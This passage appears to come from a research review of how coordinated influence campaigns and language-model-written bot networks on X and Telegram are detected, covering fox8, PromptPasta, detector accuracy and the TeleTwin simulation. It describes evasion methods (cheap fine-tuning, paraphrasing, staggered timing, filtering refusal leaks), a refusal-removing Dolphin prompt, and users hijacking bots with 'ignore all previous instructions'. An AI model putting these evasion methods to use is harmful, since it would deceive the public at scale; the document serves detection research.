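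Most cross-platform connections were between X and Telegram. The accounts linking the clusters included an X account with 32,000 followers and Telegram channels with up to 24,000 subscribers. The most shared websites were highly partisan. On Telegram, about 1% of accounts posted nearly half of all links to Russian state-affiliated media, and none of these accounts was connected to a media organization.

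These links are a good starting point for an investigation, but they don't prove that one group ran the accounts. Many of the profiles referred to conspiracy theories such as QAnon or a flat earth, and people who believe such theories may follow the same channels and share the same links without anyone directing them. The evidence that the accounts promoted particular websites across platforms is stronger than the evidence that a single operator was behind the promotion.

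The Facebook accounts remained largely separate. This could mean that the campaigns avoided Facebook, but the researchers also had far less data from it, with about 46,000 posts compared with 6 million from X and 4.3 million from Telegram.

Cinus and colleagues also ran an AI-text detector. Coordinated Telegram channels posted significantly more AI-generated text than other channels, but coordinated Facebook accounts posted less than other accounts. The detector missed about 40% of the AI-generated texts in a Telegram test and a third in a Facebook test, so the true shares were probably higher. Even so, the opposite results on the two platforms suggest that AI-generated text alone is a poor sign of coordination.

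### Real communities and missing answers

The same study shows that the coordination a detector correctly identifies may not be deceptive. By comparing the wording of Facebook posts, the researchers identified 16 coordinated accounts, all belonging to The Young Turks, a left-leaning media network. A media company has good reason to publish similar posts on its own pages, and the researchers found almost nothing misleading in these posts.

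Fans and activists cause the same problem without belonging to one organization. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok organized to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then stay away. Mannocci and colleagues recount that Facebook's head of security said the company wouldn't have treated this as CIB, because the participants didn't use fake accounts or try to mislead Facebook's users. But they acted together on a common plan, which is what a similarity network detects. Students of the same engagement-farming course can look coordinated too.

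Researchers often try to separate fake groups from real ones by estimating how automated the accounts are, but this is unreliable because people can run fake accounts by hand and real people can use automatic posting apps. Pacheco and colleagues found that in two of three cases, a bot detector classified most of the coordinated accounts as human. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) concludes that research has been much more successful at finding coordination than at telling whether it is authentic. Platforms can check devices and payment details, which outsiders usually can't see.

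Measuring precision or recall requires a list of accounts whose true status is known. *Towards Detecting Inauthentic Coordination in Twitter Likes Data* (2023) points out that researchers have no such list for inauthentic coordination. When people label the flagged accounts by hand, the result also depends on what they are asked to judge. Pacheco and colleagues counted a flagged account as correct if it was coordinated, so real activists working together could raise the precision.

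Lists of accounts that platforms have removed are the usual substitute. In 2018, Twitter began to publish data on operations it attributed to governments. A detector that does well on such data may be good at finding state propaganda but could perform quite differently on commercial farms. Like takedown reports, the lists cover only accounts that the platform caught, so a detector that relies on the same signs as the platform will score well while missing the same accounts. Giglietto et al. (2023) warn in *A Workflow to Detect, Monitor, and Update Lists* that lists go out of date as operators replace their accounts, which leads studies to underestimate the problem.

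Cinus and colleagues tested their method on labeled accounts from 26 influence operations and a group of ordinary users. Its precision was above 90%, but its recall was only about 10%, so it missed about nine out of ten campaign accounts. The high precision may not carry over to a whole platform. In a hypothetical test with 1,000 accounts of each kind, the detector would find 100 campaign accounts and wrongly flag about 11 ordinary ones. With the same error rates among 100,000 accounts, including 1,000 from a campaign, it would still find 100 campaign accounts but wrongly flag about 1,100 ordinary ones, and its precision would fall to about 8%.

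Researchers can also simulate a social network, sometimes using language models to play both the ordinary users and the accounts in a coordinated campaign. They then know exactly which accounts are coordinated and can gradually make the campaign harder to detect. How much a detector's score in such a test is worth depends on how realistic the simulated campaign is, and checking that still requires data on real campaigns.

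## Networks on X whose posts were written by language models

Researchers know of few real campaigns written by language models, and they found most of those because an operator made a mistake. One of the earliest large cases dates from the spring of 2023, when X was still called Twitter.

### The fox8 botnet

ChatGPT used to refuse requests with stock phrases that identified it as an AI. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter posts from October 2022 to April 2023 for one of these phrases, "as an ai language model," and found it in 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand, and 76 seemed to belong to people who were just sharing ChatGPT's answers.

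Some of the other accounts kept linking to the same three supposed news sites. The researchers treated all the accounts that linked to these sites as one botnet, a group of automated accounts under common control. They named the botnet, which had 1,140 accounts, fox8 after one of the sites. The refusals led the researchers to the botnet, but they used the shared links, a sign of coordination, to decide which accounts to count.

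The three sites were registered within two days of each other in February 2023 and had the same IP address. They took their articles from outlets such as Forbes and Vox, and used pop-ups to urge visitors to install suspicious software. Most of the bots' hashtags and most of the outside accounts they promoted concerned cryptocurrency. In *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs*, Menczer later described the botnet as involved in crypto scams.

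About 3% of the bots' tweets linked to the three sites, which comes to about 5,000 links at roughly 150 tweets per account. If each link had drawn ten visitors, the links would have brought in about $500 at the one cent per visit used earlier for ad-funded websites, so the operators probably hoped to earn more from the software or from scam victims.

Most of the accounts were more than seven years old, which suggests that the operators bought them, stole them or stored them for years. The accounts posted selfies copied from Instagram and other sites, and mixed original tweets, replies and retweets in similar proportions. Each bot followed about 13 others. Follower counts vary far more among real users, so Yang and Menczer concluded that someone had engineered these connections.

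### How detectors scored the bots

Botometer, a tool that rated Twitter accounts on more than 1,000 features, classified almost all the bots as human. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT existed.

Two detectors of machine-written text also failed to identify the bots' tweets reliably. GPTZero, a commercial product, put the probability of machine writing near zero for all the tweets, even those containing ChatGPT's refusals. OpenAI's own classifier gave the refusals high scores, but its scores for the bots' other tweets covered the whole range.

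Averaging OpenAI's scores over each account worked better. The bots averaged 57.7 out of 100, and a comparison group of human accounts averaged 48.6. A cutoff of 52.7 gave an F1 score of 0.84, a measure that is high only when precision and recall are both high. This result is optimistic because the researchers chose the cutoff that worked best on these same accounts, half of which were bots.

The cutoff flagged 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts, or 41%. Only a few of the 250 highest-scoring accounts looked suspicious in a manual check. Many of the errors involved people with one or two very short tweets, such as "thank you" and "amen," which both scored above 60.

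Yang and Menczer thought that comparing accounts would expose the fox8 bots, because they shared links and hashtags and replied to one another. But they didn't test this on a mixture of bots and ordinary users. Such a test would also have favored a detector based on links, because they had used those links to choose the bots.

### A network without links

Investigators had much less to compare in the next network. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes at least 400 X accounts that mostly praised officials in the second Trump administration. The name combines "prompt" with "copypasta," a block of text that people paste repeatedly. The accounts only replied to other people's posts, usually 5 to 15 minutes later. They used few hashtags and no links or pictures.

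Within each set of replies, the wording changed while the subject, the attitude and some of the vocabulary stayed the same. The accounts repeatedly called Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, honest and transparent, but in different sentences. Other posts opened by stating a political identity, with phrases such as "As a conservative." A measure of semantic similarity might group these replies together, but it might also include similar praise from real supporters.

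On other subjects, the accounts' opinions varied too. The television presenter Rachel Maddow featured in about a fifth of the network's posts in late January 2025, and the same account could praise her one day and attack her another. In July, when the Justice Department announced that it would not release a "client list" of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, some accounts defended the decision and others condemned it.

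Alethea thinks the models were reflecting the online discussion instead of following a fixed script. They may have matched the attitude of whichever post they were answering. In that case, comparing posts by meaning could place an account closer to strangers in the same discussion than to the rest of its network.

The strongest clues came from account details and posting times rather than the text of the posts. Most of the accounts had been created on the same few dates, and no major event explained the surges. Some shared a profile picture. The accounts posted almost entirely on weekdays, between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Eastern time.

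The operators also made mistakes that a human editor would probably have caught, such as the hashtag #Trump2021 and misspellings of Leavitt's first name. One account posted what looked like a chatbot's error message. Alethea got Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce the same message word for word, which suggests that the operators used Gemini for at least some posts. When the analysts asked Gemini about the message, its output described the text as sounding like a Google model's, but a chatbot's output is weak evidence of where a text came from.

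Alethea sells a detection platform called Artemis, so it benefits if customers think varied wording is hard to detect. Its summary for corporate communications teams, *How Generative AI Is Being Used and Confused by Inauthentic Influence Campaigns*, warns them not to rely on traditional media monitoring alone and ends with an invitation to request a demonstration. According to the summary, Artemis found some of the coordination through account details and posting behavior, but the varied wording made the wider network harder to find. The summary gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot judge how much harder.

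### How large the network was, and who ran it

The research group Bot Blocker later counted more than 1,360 accounts, according to The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration*. Alethea has linked its findings to this larger network. About 80% of the accounts were created in September and October 2024, long before Alethea's report, so its analysts probably missed more than 600 accounts that already existed.

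The Insider reports a total of 123,000 replies and 4.7 million views, or about 38 views per reply. At the payout rate used earlier, $0.10 per thousand views, those views would be worth $470, or 35 cents per account, which is enough to pay for phone verification but little else.

The Insider says researchers at Clemson University also helped to discover the network. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) had described at least 686 X accounts that replied to posts in support of Republican candidates and hid this among comments about sports. It is unclear how many of these accounts are among the 1,360.

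The Clemson researchers could tell which models the operators used because the accounts posted parts of their instructions. The operators began with an OpenAI model and switched in June 2024 to Dolphin, a model tuned to refuse fewer requests. After the switch, some posts still included notes about complying with the user's request, and a few mentioned saving kittens. Those mentions came from a published prompt for Dolphin, which includes a warning that a kitten will die whenever the model refuses to answer.

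Alethea could not attribute its network to any person, organization or country. The posting hours are consistent with an American office, but someone abroad could schedule posts for American readers, and anyone can use Gemini. Linvill and Warren considered a domestic campaign possible, if not likely, because the accounts had taken sides in Republican primaries and a dispute over a state voting law. The choice of targets is indirect evidence, though, and doesn't identify a client.

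Investigators had more evidence about the groups of pro-Trump accounts that The Insider describes. X's location data linked the accounts to countries such as Vietnam and Cambodia, though almost all those in the largest group claimed to be in Boston. Posts occasionally slipped into Vietnamese or Burmese. A more careful operator could prevent the language slips with an automatic check and hide the location with a virtual private network (VPN).

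### Judging one post at a time

A detector that recognized machine writing in a single post could flag these accounts without comparing them with one another. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) tested how well such detection works when an operator takes easy steps to sound like a real user. They collected 11,000 human tweets on 11 controversial topics from before March 2022 and generated 505,159 posts to compare with them.

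The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and two small Llama models from Meta. In some tests, the models paraphrased a human tweet or wrote ten variations of it. In others, they received only a description of the tweet's topic and stance.

The researchers also fine-tuned each model, which means they trained it further on examples of the desired style, in this case either 800 or 2,000 tweets on random subjects. Fine-tuning took between ten minutes and three hours and cost between 3 cents and $26 per model. Spread across 100,000 posts, even the highest cost adds less than 0.03 cents per post.

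Fine-tuning removed most of the differences in style. The original GPT-4o wrote longer tweets than people do and used far more emojis, but the fine-tuned version was close to the human tweets on both. The table shows the detectors' accuracy on posts that GPT-4o wrote from a topic description. People wrote half of the posts in each test, so guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Original GPT-4o | Fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets |
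|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on posts from the same model | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Binoculars | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| ChatGPT Detector | 55.1% | 51.0% |
| OpenAI's older detector | 38.0% | 51.6% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The first row is a best case, because an investigator would rarely have labeled posts from an operator's private model. The other detectors in the table were used as supplied. Binoculars measures how well two openly available language models predict a text. The ChatGPT Detector and OpenAI's tool are classifiers trained on older machine-written text. The human result comes from a study with 250 online participants.

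A classifier that the researchers trained on posts from the original models scored only 50% to 56% on posts from the fine-tuned ones. Training on posts from a similar fine-tuned model worked better. On posts from the GPT-4o version fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets, a classifier trained on posts from the 800-tweet version was 69.4% accurate, compared with 71.9% for one trained on the 2,000-tweet version's own posts. The main problem in this case was how closely the posts resembled human ones, so better training data would have helped little.

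An operator can make generated posts harder to detect even without fine-tuning. One simple way is to have a model write variations of a human tweet. When GPT-4o wrote ten variations of a human tweet, GPTZero's accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 94.5% for posts written from a description.

The study covers only short English posts and models from 2024. Dawkins and colleagues did not try to evade detectors beyond imitating the style of Twitter, so a determined operator might evade them even more effectively. The researchers recommend combining text detection with information about accounts and the connections between them.

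### Training on imitations of real users

Better training data can make text detectors considerably more accurate against models that have not been fine-tuned. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, built a dataset that pairs each human message with a generated one. They took the human messages from Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages. For each user, one model summarized the user's interests and opinions from earlier messages. Another model then wrote a reply at the point in a discussion where the user had replied, sometimes using examples of the user's replies in similar discussions.

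This produced 263,594 pairs. Because both messages in a pair come from the same discussion, a classifier can't succeed just by learning which topics bots prefer. The researchers also told the models to match the length of the human message, and removed most of the long dashes and curly quotation marks that might show a model wrote the text.

The best classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.969 on single messages from users it had not seen in training. On the fox8 accounts and their human comparison group, which were not used in training, the best ROC-AUC for single messages was only 0.722, but it rose to 0.989 when the researchers averaged the scores of each account's messages.

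A simple model shows why averaging helps so much. Let d be the gap between the average scores of generated and human posts, measured in standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, averaging n independent posts per account gives

ROC-AUC = Φ(d√(n/2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A ROC-AUC of 0.72 for single posts means that d is about 0.82. With 20 posts per account, the formula gives 0.995. The classifier that performed best on fox8 accounts actually reached about 0.97 with 20 posts. It probably fell short because posts by one person aren't independent. Someone who always writes formally may get a high score every time, and averaging can't correct that.

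Fox8 is also an easy test. Trokhymovych and colleagues caution that its posts come from early models and that its bots had revealed themselves, so detectors may do much worse on current bots. In their own data, messages were harder to detect when they came from the larger of the two models or when the model was given examples of the user's past replies.

The study did not include fine-tuned models. It argues that fine-tuning a model to impersonate users takes far more resources and is therefore less likely at scale. Copying particular individuals may well be expensive, but Dawkins and colleagues needed at most $26 to imitate tweets in general. Nobody has yet shown that the new classifiers can detect tweets produced by that cheaper method.

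Averaging also requires enough posts from each account. The accounts in Alethea's network posted about once a day, so collecting 20 posts from one would take almost three weeks. An operator could abandon each account before then, but verifying an account costs ten cents, or half a cent per post over 20 posts, which is far more than generating the text costs.

Even with a perfect detector of machine writing, investigators would still need to compare accounts, because some people use a chatbot to write in a second language and some campaigns employ human writers. Trokhymovych and colleagues advise against automatic bans based on their classifier. An investigator could instead use its scores to choose which accounts to check for shared creation dates, pictures or targets.

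### The networks nobody has found

*Finding Language Models in Influence Operations* (Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) warned that campaigns exposed by error messages would probably be the lowest in quality. A basic keyword filter can block such messages before an account posts them. Researchers can therefore learn from the known networks how careless operators work, but much less about how many other networks exist. No one knows what proportion of operators make a visible mistake. If half do, three discovered networks imply a total of about six, but if only one in a hundred does, they imply about 300.

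The same problem affects the measured size of a known network. Yang and Menczer compared the 1,140 bots in fox8 with 7,972 other accounts that had posted the refusal phrase. The two groups add up to exactly the 9,112 accounts in their original search, so every bot they counted had posted the phrase at least once. Any bot in the network that never posted it is missing from the total.

Searching for refusals also finds posts on some subjects more often than others. Of the 1,205 recent fox8 tweets that revealed that a chatbot had written them, 81% came from requests for harmful content. A chatbot is unlikely to refuse to write captions about cakes or log cabins, so this search would rarely find ordinary engagement bait.

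Other detection methods also miss some bots. DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) describes users who exposed bots by replying "ignore all previous instructions" and giving them a new task. This works only on bots that answer, and the accounts in the Clemson study never did. The US Justice Department disrupted a Russian network of 968 X accounts that spread AI-generated propaganda, according to VOA. Law enforcement can obtain evidence that outside researchers can't, but it is less likely to investigate a scheme to earn advertising money.

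Platforms can see more of a network than outsiders can. Moon (2026) reports in *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* that X found 200,000 accounts in a single farm, of which about 200 allegedly focused on opposing American data centers. An outsider who searched for posts on that subject would have found only about one in a thousand of the farm's accounts. Stan (2026) reports in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that a researcher who checked the data center bots found that most had no engagement at all. Even a huge farm can therefore go unnoticed by ordinary users.

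Operators also learn from removals. In July 2026, X spent 24 hours posting live updates on its campaign against chatbot-written spam. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) describes the updates as a look at how the spam evolves and how X responds. Such updates may help other platforms, but spammers can also read them.

Running a text detector on a large sample of posts is one way to avoid depending on mistakes. Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond speculation* with posts on X about the 2024 US election. The share flagged as machine-written rose from 0.44% in January to 2.39% in November.

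These percentages may not match the true share of generated posts because the detection method makes errors. In a test on other social media posts, it found 49.9% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged 1.08% of the human ones, so false positives alone could account for January's 0.44%. Macko and colleagues cite a precision of at least 93%, but they measured it on test sets in which at least half of the texts were machine-written. If only 2% of posts were machine-written, the same error rates would give a precision of about 49%.

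If the error rates stayed the same, the increase in the share of posts flagged is more informative than its level. That share rose by 1.95 percentage points. Dividing the rise by the difference between the two detection rates (0.499 − 0.011) shows that the true share of generated posts rose by about four percentage points. Some of that increase must have come from ordinary users, who had access to the same chatbots.

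## A controlled test of coordination detectors on Telegram

Researchers can create a campaign themselves instead of waiting for an operator to make a mistake. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, did this with data from Telegram, a messaging app where public channels broadcast posts to subscribers. They had a language model write posts for invented channels, mixed these with data from real channels and measured how well five detectors could tell the invented channels from the real ones. The invented channels never appeared on Telegram.

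The real data consist of 1.07 million messages that 195 channels published between March and August 2025. The researchers started with six channels that covered the Israel-Gaza and Israel-Iran conflicts. They followed forwarded messages to find more channels, then searched for viewpoints they had missed. They kept everything the channels published in English or Russian, and only about a fifth of it concerned these conflicts.

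### What the campaigns posted

Most of the invented campaigns had ten channels. Each channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten cover posts a day, which the model wrote in response to that day's headlines. It usually also published four posts a day with the campaign's message, which made up 29% of its output.

All the messages were fictional. Some named an invented organization, such as a relief group that supposedly diverted aid convoys. Others were vague rumors, such as a claim that a new humanitarian corridor would open, and contained no unusual name for detectors to match.

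The researchers tested 20 configurations:

| Group | Number | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 8 | Four writing styles, each with two kinds of timing |
| Size | 2 | Five or 20 channels instead of ten |
| Links | 2 | Campaign posts included the same web address |
| Crisis | 3 | The campaign ran during the Israel–Iran war of June 2025 instead of a calmer period in July |
| Vague messages | 5 | No distinctive names, and in two cases only one campaign post a day |

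In the simplest style, every channel posted the same text. In the others, the model paraphrased the message for each channel, wrote half the versions in Russian and half in English, or restated it in each channel's voice. The channels either posted within five minutes of a set time or spread their posts over six hours. The researchers generated every campaign three times with different cover channels, and the results below are averages.

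### The five detectors

Each detector looks for one kind of similarity between channels:

- identical text within an hour, not counting Telegram's labeled forwards
- the same web address within an hour
- posts in the same two-minute intervals more often than the channels' activity would predict
- similar words within six hours, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6
- similar meaning within six hours, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 between embeddings

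The last detector uses a model that produces similar embeddings for English and Russian texts with the same meaning, so it can match a post with its translation.

The detectors that count matching posts then calculate the strength of the tie between channels i and j as

w(i,j) = c(i,j) / √(n(i)n(j))

where c(i,j) is the number of matching pairs of posts and n is the number of original posts by each channel. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. Without the division, the researchers found, large news channels ranked above the campaign.

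### Results for each signal

The table gives the ROC-AUC for half of the configurations. The campaigns have ten channels and four campaign posts a day unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Campaign | Identical text | Shared link | Timing | Similar words | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, simultaneous | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, simultaneous | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
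| Paraphrased, spread out | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Russian and English, spread out | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, spread out, with link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, spread out, five channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, spread out, during the crisis | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Vague message, paraphrased, spread out | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
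| Vague message, paraphrased, spread out, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Vague message, own voices, spread out, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The identical-text detector found copied campaigns perfectly but scored between 0.36 and 0.53 on all others. A score below 0.5 means campaign channels tended to rank below ordinary ones. This probably happened because real news channels sometimes publish the same agency text, while the reworded campaigns rarely repeated text.

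Timing also worked only when the channels posted together, with a ROC-AUC of 0.95 to 0.97, compared with 0.42 to 0.54 when they spread their posts over six hours.

The shared-link detector found every campaign that used a link, even when the posts had different wording and were hours apart. If two channels each post at a random moment in the six-hour period, the chance that they post within an hour of each other is about 31%. Over two weeks with four campaign posts a day, that gives about 17 matches. The chance that they post in the same two-minute interval is one in 180, so the timing detector would find fewer than one match on average.

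Comparing words still worked fairly well on paraphrases that mentioned an invented organization, because they kept its name. It did worse when the campaign was smaller, the messages were vague, or the war generated heavy news traffic.

Semantic similarity was the only signal that worked in all 18 configurations with four campaign posts a day, and its ROC-AUC rounded to 1.00 in each. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring channels, taking as many as there were in the campaign, at least 87% of them belonged to it. Translation made no difference. Rewording posts therefore defeated the detector that looked for copied text, but not the one that compared meaning.

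### Why one post a day was hard to find

When each channel posted a vague message only once a day, the semantic detector's ROC-AUC fell to 0.94 for paraphrases and 0.87 for messages in each channel's own voice. Those values are still fairly high, but precision among the ten highest-scoring channels was only 0.10 and 0.03, respectively. The second figure amounts to one campaign channel across three lists of ten, about as many as random selection would find.

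With a ROC-AUC of 0.87, an average campaign channel ranks above 87% of the 195 ordinary channels, so about 25 ordinary channels rank above it. At 0.94, about 12 still do, which is enough to fill the top ten.

The scoring formula explains why the quieter campaign ranked so low. For simplicity, this example assumes that each campaign post matches exactly one post in every other campaign channel and that cover posts match nothing. A channel with four campaign posts a day publishes 98 posts in a week, 28 of them for the campaign. Each of its ties then has a strength of 28/98, or 0.29, and its score, the sum of the five strongest ties, is 1.43. With one campaign post a day, each tie has a strength of 7/77, or 0.09, and the score is 0.45.

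In the first week of July, the median score among 100 of the real channels was 0.14, and a tenth of them scored above 0.44. The louder campaign would therefore score far higher than most real channels, while the quieter one would score about the same as the tenth that most resemble one another.

### What the false-positive rate means in practice

To compare errors, Antonakaki and Ioannidis set each detector's cutoff to catch 80% of the campaign channels. For the quiet campaign written in the channels' own voices, the semantic detector then wrongly flagged 16.6% of ordinary channels.

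Let C be the number of campaign channels, N the number of ordinary ones, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. The precision is

RC / (RC + FN)

With 10 campaign channels and 195 ordinary ones, the detector catches 8 of the campaign channels and wrongly flags about 32 ordinary ones. Its precision, the share of flagged channels that belong to campaigns, is therefore about 20% (8 of 40).

For campaigns with four posts a day, the false-positive rate was at most 0.3%, or less than one of the 195 ordinary channels, and precision was about 93%. But if the same error rates applied to 10,000 ordinary channels, the detector would wrongly flag about 30, and its precision would drop to 21%. For the quiet campaign, it would wrongly flag 1,660, and only about one in 200 flagged channels would belong to the campaign. Investigators would also have to choose the cutoff without knowing which level catches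 80% of the campaign.

A larger population can also make a campaign harder to detect in the first place. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, calculated how strong the similarities within a group must be for a detector to notice it. They scored pairs of accounts so that independent pairs average zero with a standard deviation of one. For a small group of k accounts in a population of n, a fast method that examines the whole table of scores needs the pairs within the group to average more than

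√n / (k − 1)

The threshold rises from about 1.6 for ten accounts among 205 to about 11 for ten among 10,010. The level below which no test is reliable, however slow, rises only from about 0.8 to 1.2. Between this level and the threshold, a detector might need an impractically long search or might not work at all. These approximations assume a single uniform group and independent scores, so real data could behave differently.

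Iannucci and colleagues also tested their approach on 26 known influence operations. They almost always found a group more tightly connected than chance would explain, but it was not always the operation. When they combined seven signals, the median precision of the groups they found was between 4% and 22%, depending on how they defined chance. The most similar accounts were often ordinary ones, as in the test with one campaign post a day.

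### Which channels the errors affect

In that test, the semantic detector wrongly flagged some kinds of channel much more often than others. It flagged 30% of channels about alternative geopolitics, 29% of those collecting open-source intelligence (OSINT), such as public footage and reports, and 27% of Iran-aligned channels. The rate was 16% for pro-Russian channels, 2% for Palestinian and Arab ones, and zero for Israeli ones.

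The word-based detector flagged a different set of channels. During the June war, it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) and 56% of the OSINT channels, but only 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. With so few Israeli channels, one more or fewer flagged would change their rate by 12.5 percentage points. Still, the contrast shows that changing detectors can shift errors from one community to another.

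The researchers attribute the errors to channels that repeat similar material because they relay the same news agencies or echo one another. Earlier work supports this. In *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) studied six Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities. They found that two English-language news aggregators, Intel Slava and DDGeopolitics, shared more phrases than any other pair of channels in posts about Ukraine. In posts about Iran and Israel, five of the six channels used phrases such as "iran supreme leader," which anyone covering the story would need.

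Some of the results counted as errors could also be correct, because the test treats all 195 real channels as ordinary and nobody knows whether any of them secretly work together.

Unconnected commercial pages that collect the same viral animal videos could score high on semantic similarity for the same reason as the OSINT channels. Suspending payments on that evidence alone would hurt small creators who follow trends, even those who break no rules.

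### A simulated Telegram

The researchers also built the simulation TeleTwin is named after. The same language model ran 100 channels, while 20 official and state-media channels published their real messages from 2025. For each session in a simulated hour, the model received a channel's description, eight of its old posts and up to 12 recent messages from other channels, and selected what to write or forward.

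An early version of the simulation reproduced some of the behavior of the real channels. Nobody told the model that a war had begun in June 2025, yet its daily number of posts about the conflicts correlated with the real number at 0.86. A simpler program, which posted more whenever official channels did, had a correlation of 0.64. But on the first day of the war, posts about the conflicts rose to only 2.2 times their usual level in the simulation, compared with 10.6 times in reality.

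All five detectors failed when the researchers ran campaigns inside an improved version of the simulation. The semantic detector scored between 0.58 and 0.61 on paraphrased campaigns, although it had found similar campaigns perfectly in the real data. At the cutoff that caught 80% of the campaign, it also flagged 62 to 72 of the 120 other channels.

The simulated channels were too similar. Even with no campaign present, their median semantic score was 6.1, about 40 times the 0.14 of their real counterparts. They all reacted to the same official messages, and the same model wrote all their posts. The whole simulated population therefore looked like a coordinated campaign to the detector.

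The comparison has a flaw, because campaign channels in the simulation also published more cover posts, averaging 45.5 a day instead of ten. Under the earlier simplifying assumptions, the extra cover posts would cut the score a channel gets from its campaign posts from 1.43 to about 0.40. But even 1.43 is less than a quarter of the simulated median, so the uniform background would probably have hidden the campaign anyway.

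When ordinary channels in the simulation could see the campaign's posts, 10 to 15 of them began to repeat its message in their own words. In each paraphrase run, 15 channels did this, and the detector wrongly flagged 11 of them. This may be weaker evidence than it looks, since the detector flagged more than half of all ordinary channels in those runs and would have caught about eight of the 15 by chance. Still, a detector that compares only meaning can't separate a campaign's members from people the campaign has persuaded, or a farm's pages from imitators of its most popular post.

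### Would a platform full of generated posts look the same?

Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest that real campaigns may become harder to find as more ordinary users write with language models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that nearly 25% of sampled webpages contained some AI-generated text by August 2026.

Measurements outside the simulation show smaller increases in similarity. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, found that websites with AI-generated or AI-assisted text were 33% more alike in meaning than other sites, with an average similarity of 0.070 compared with 0.053.

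A new writing tool on the petition site Change.org came closer to TeleTwin's conditions, because all its users got the same model and hidden instructions. The site introduced the tool in the United States, Britain and Canada 11 weeks before Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used Australia for comparison and estimated that access to the tool raised the average similarity between petitions by 23%, from 0.240 to about 0.296. More than half of the petitions written with access to the tool were AI-generated.

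On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, nearly all the posts are generated, but different people set up the agents. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) compared Moltbook with Reddit in 2008, during the first months when Reddit users could create their own communities. The average distance in meaning between communities was 0.615 on Moltbook and 0.662 on Reddit, so Moltbook's communities were only slightly more alike. Posts within a community also tended to be more alike on Moltbook. The two samples are 18 years apart and cover different subjects, so AI may not explain the whole difference.

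These averages are not directly comparable with the 40-fold difference in TeleTwin, which depends on how many pairs of posts exceed a high cutoff. A small increase in average similarity can produce many more such pairs. If similarity scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15 (an invented figure), a rise in the average from 0.240 to 0.296, as on Change.org, would more than quadruple the share of pairs above 0.85, from about 24 to 111 per million.

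Even so, the simulation probably exaggerates what will happen on real platforms. It used one model and a narrow set of news sources, whereas people use many models and write about their own lives. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) found that simulated people's responses varied 20 to 300 times less than those of real people, which suggests that such simulations are generally far too uniform. Calculating the same semantic score for real channels every year would show whether they are moving toward TeleTwin's result.

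The effect could be stronger than average in the niches where engagement farmers work, because students of the same course already use the same prompts and topics.

### What a farm would lose by hiding

TeleTwin's campaigns spread political rumors and earned no money, so applying the results to commercial farms is an inference. Whether it holds depends on how each farm makes money.

A website funded by advertising needs visitors, so a farm that sends it traffic can't stop using links without losing income. Links are therefore a more reliable signal of traffic arbitrage than of propaganda, which can deliver its whole message in the post. But TeleTwin's channels all put the same address in the post itself. A detector with the same rule would find less if a farm divided its traffic among hundreds of sites, as the AutoBait network could have done, and it would miss links in comments or screenshots.

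Slowing down also costs a commercial farm more than a state, which doesn't depend on views for its income. In the profit model's example with cheap content, an account publishes 20 posts a day and earns $33 over 20 days. If it published a quarter as many posts and got a quarter of the views, it would earn $4.50 in the same period and would have to last 80 days to make $33.

However, the quiet channels in TeleTwin still published 11 posts a day, compared with 14 for the others. The main difference was that fewer of their posts repeated the campaign's message. A farm that earns its money from creator payouts has no message to repeat, and its equivalent of a cover post can earn money too. It could post about cakes on one page and motorcycles on another, which would leave a semantic detector little similarity to detect.

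A farm's need for views may still make its posts more alike. FutureRiderUS went back to videos of animals in danger when another subject failed, and a farm with many pages has the same reason to repeat a successful theme on all of them. If varied posts attract fewer views, a farm would lose money by making its posts less alike, but no one has measured how much.

The table sets out these inferences for each source of income.

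| Source of income | What the farm needs | What a detector could compare |
|---|---|---|
| Ads on its own websites | Visitors | Web addresses, including those in comments and pictures |
| Scams | A way for victims to respond and pay | Contact details, scam sites and payment links |
| Creator payouts | Views | Themes that several pages keep repeating |
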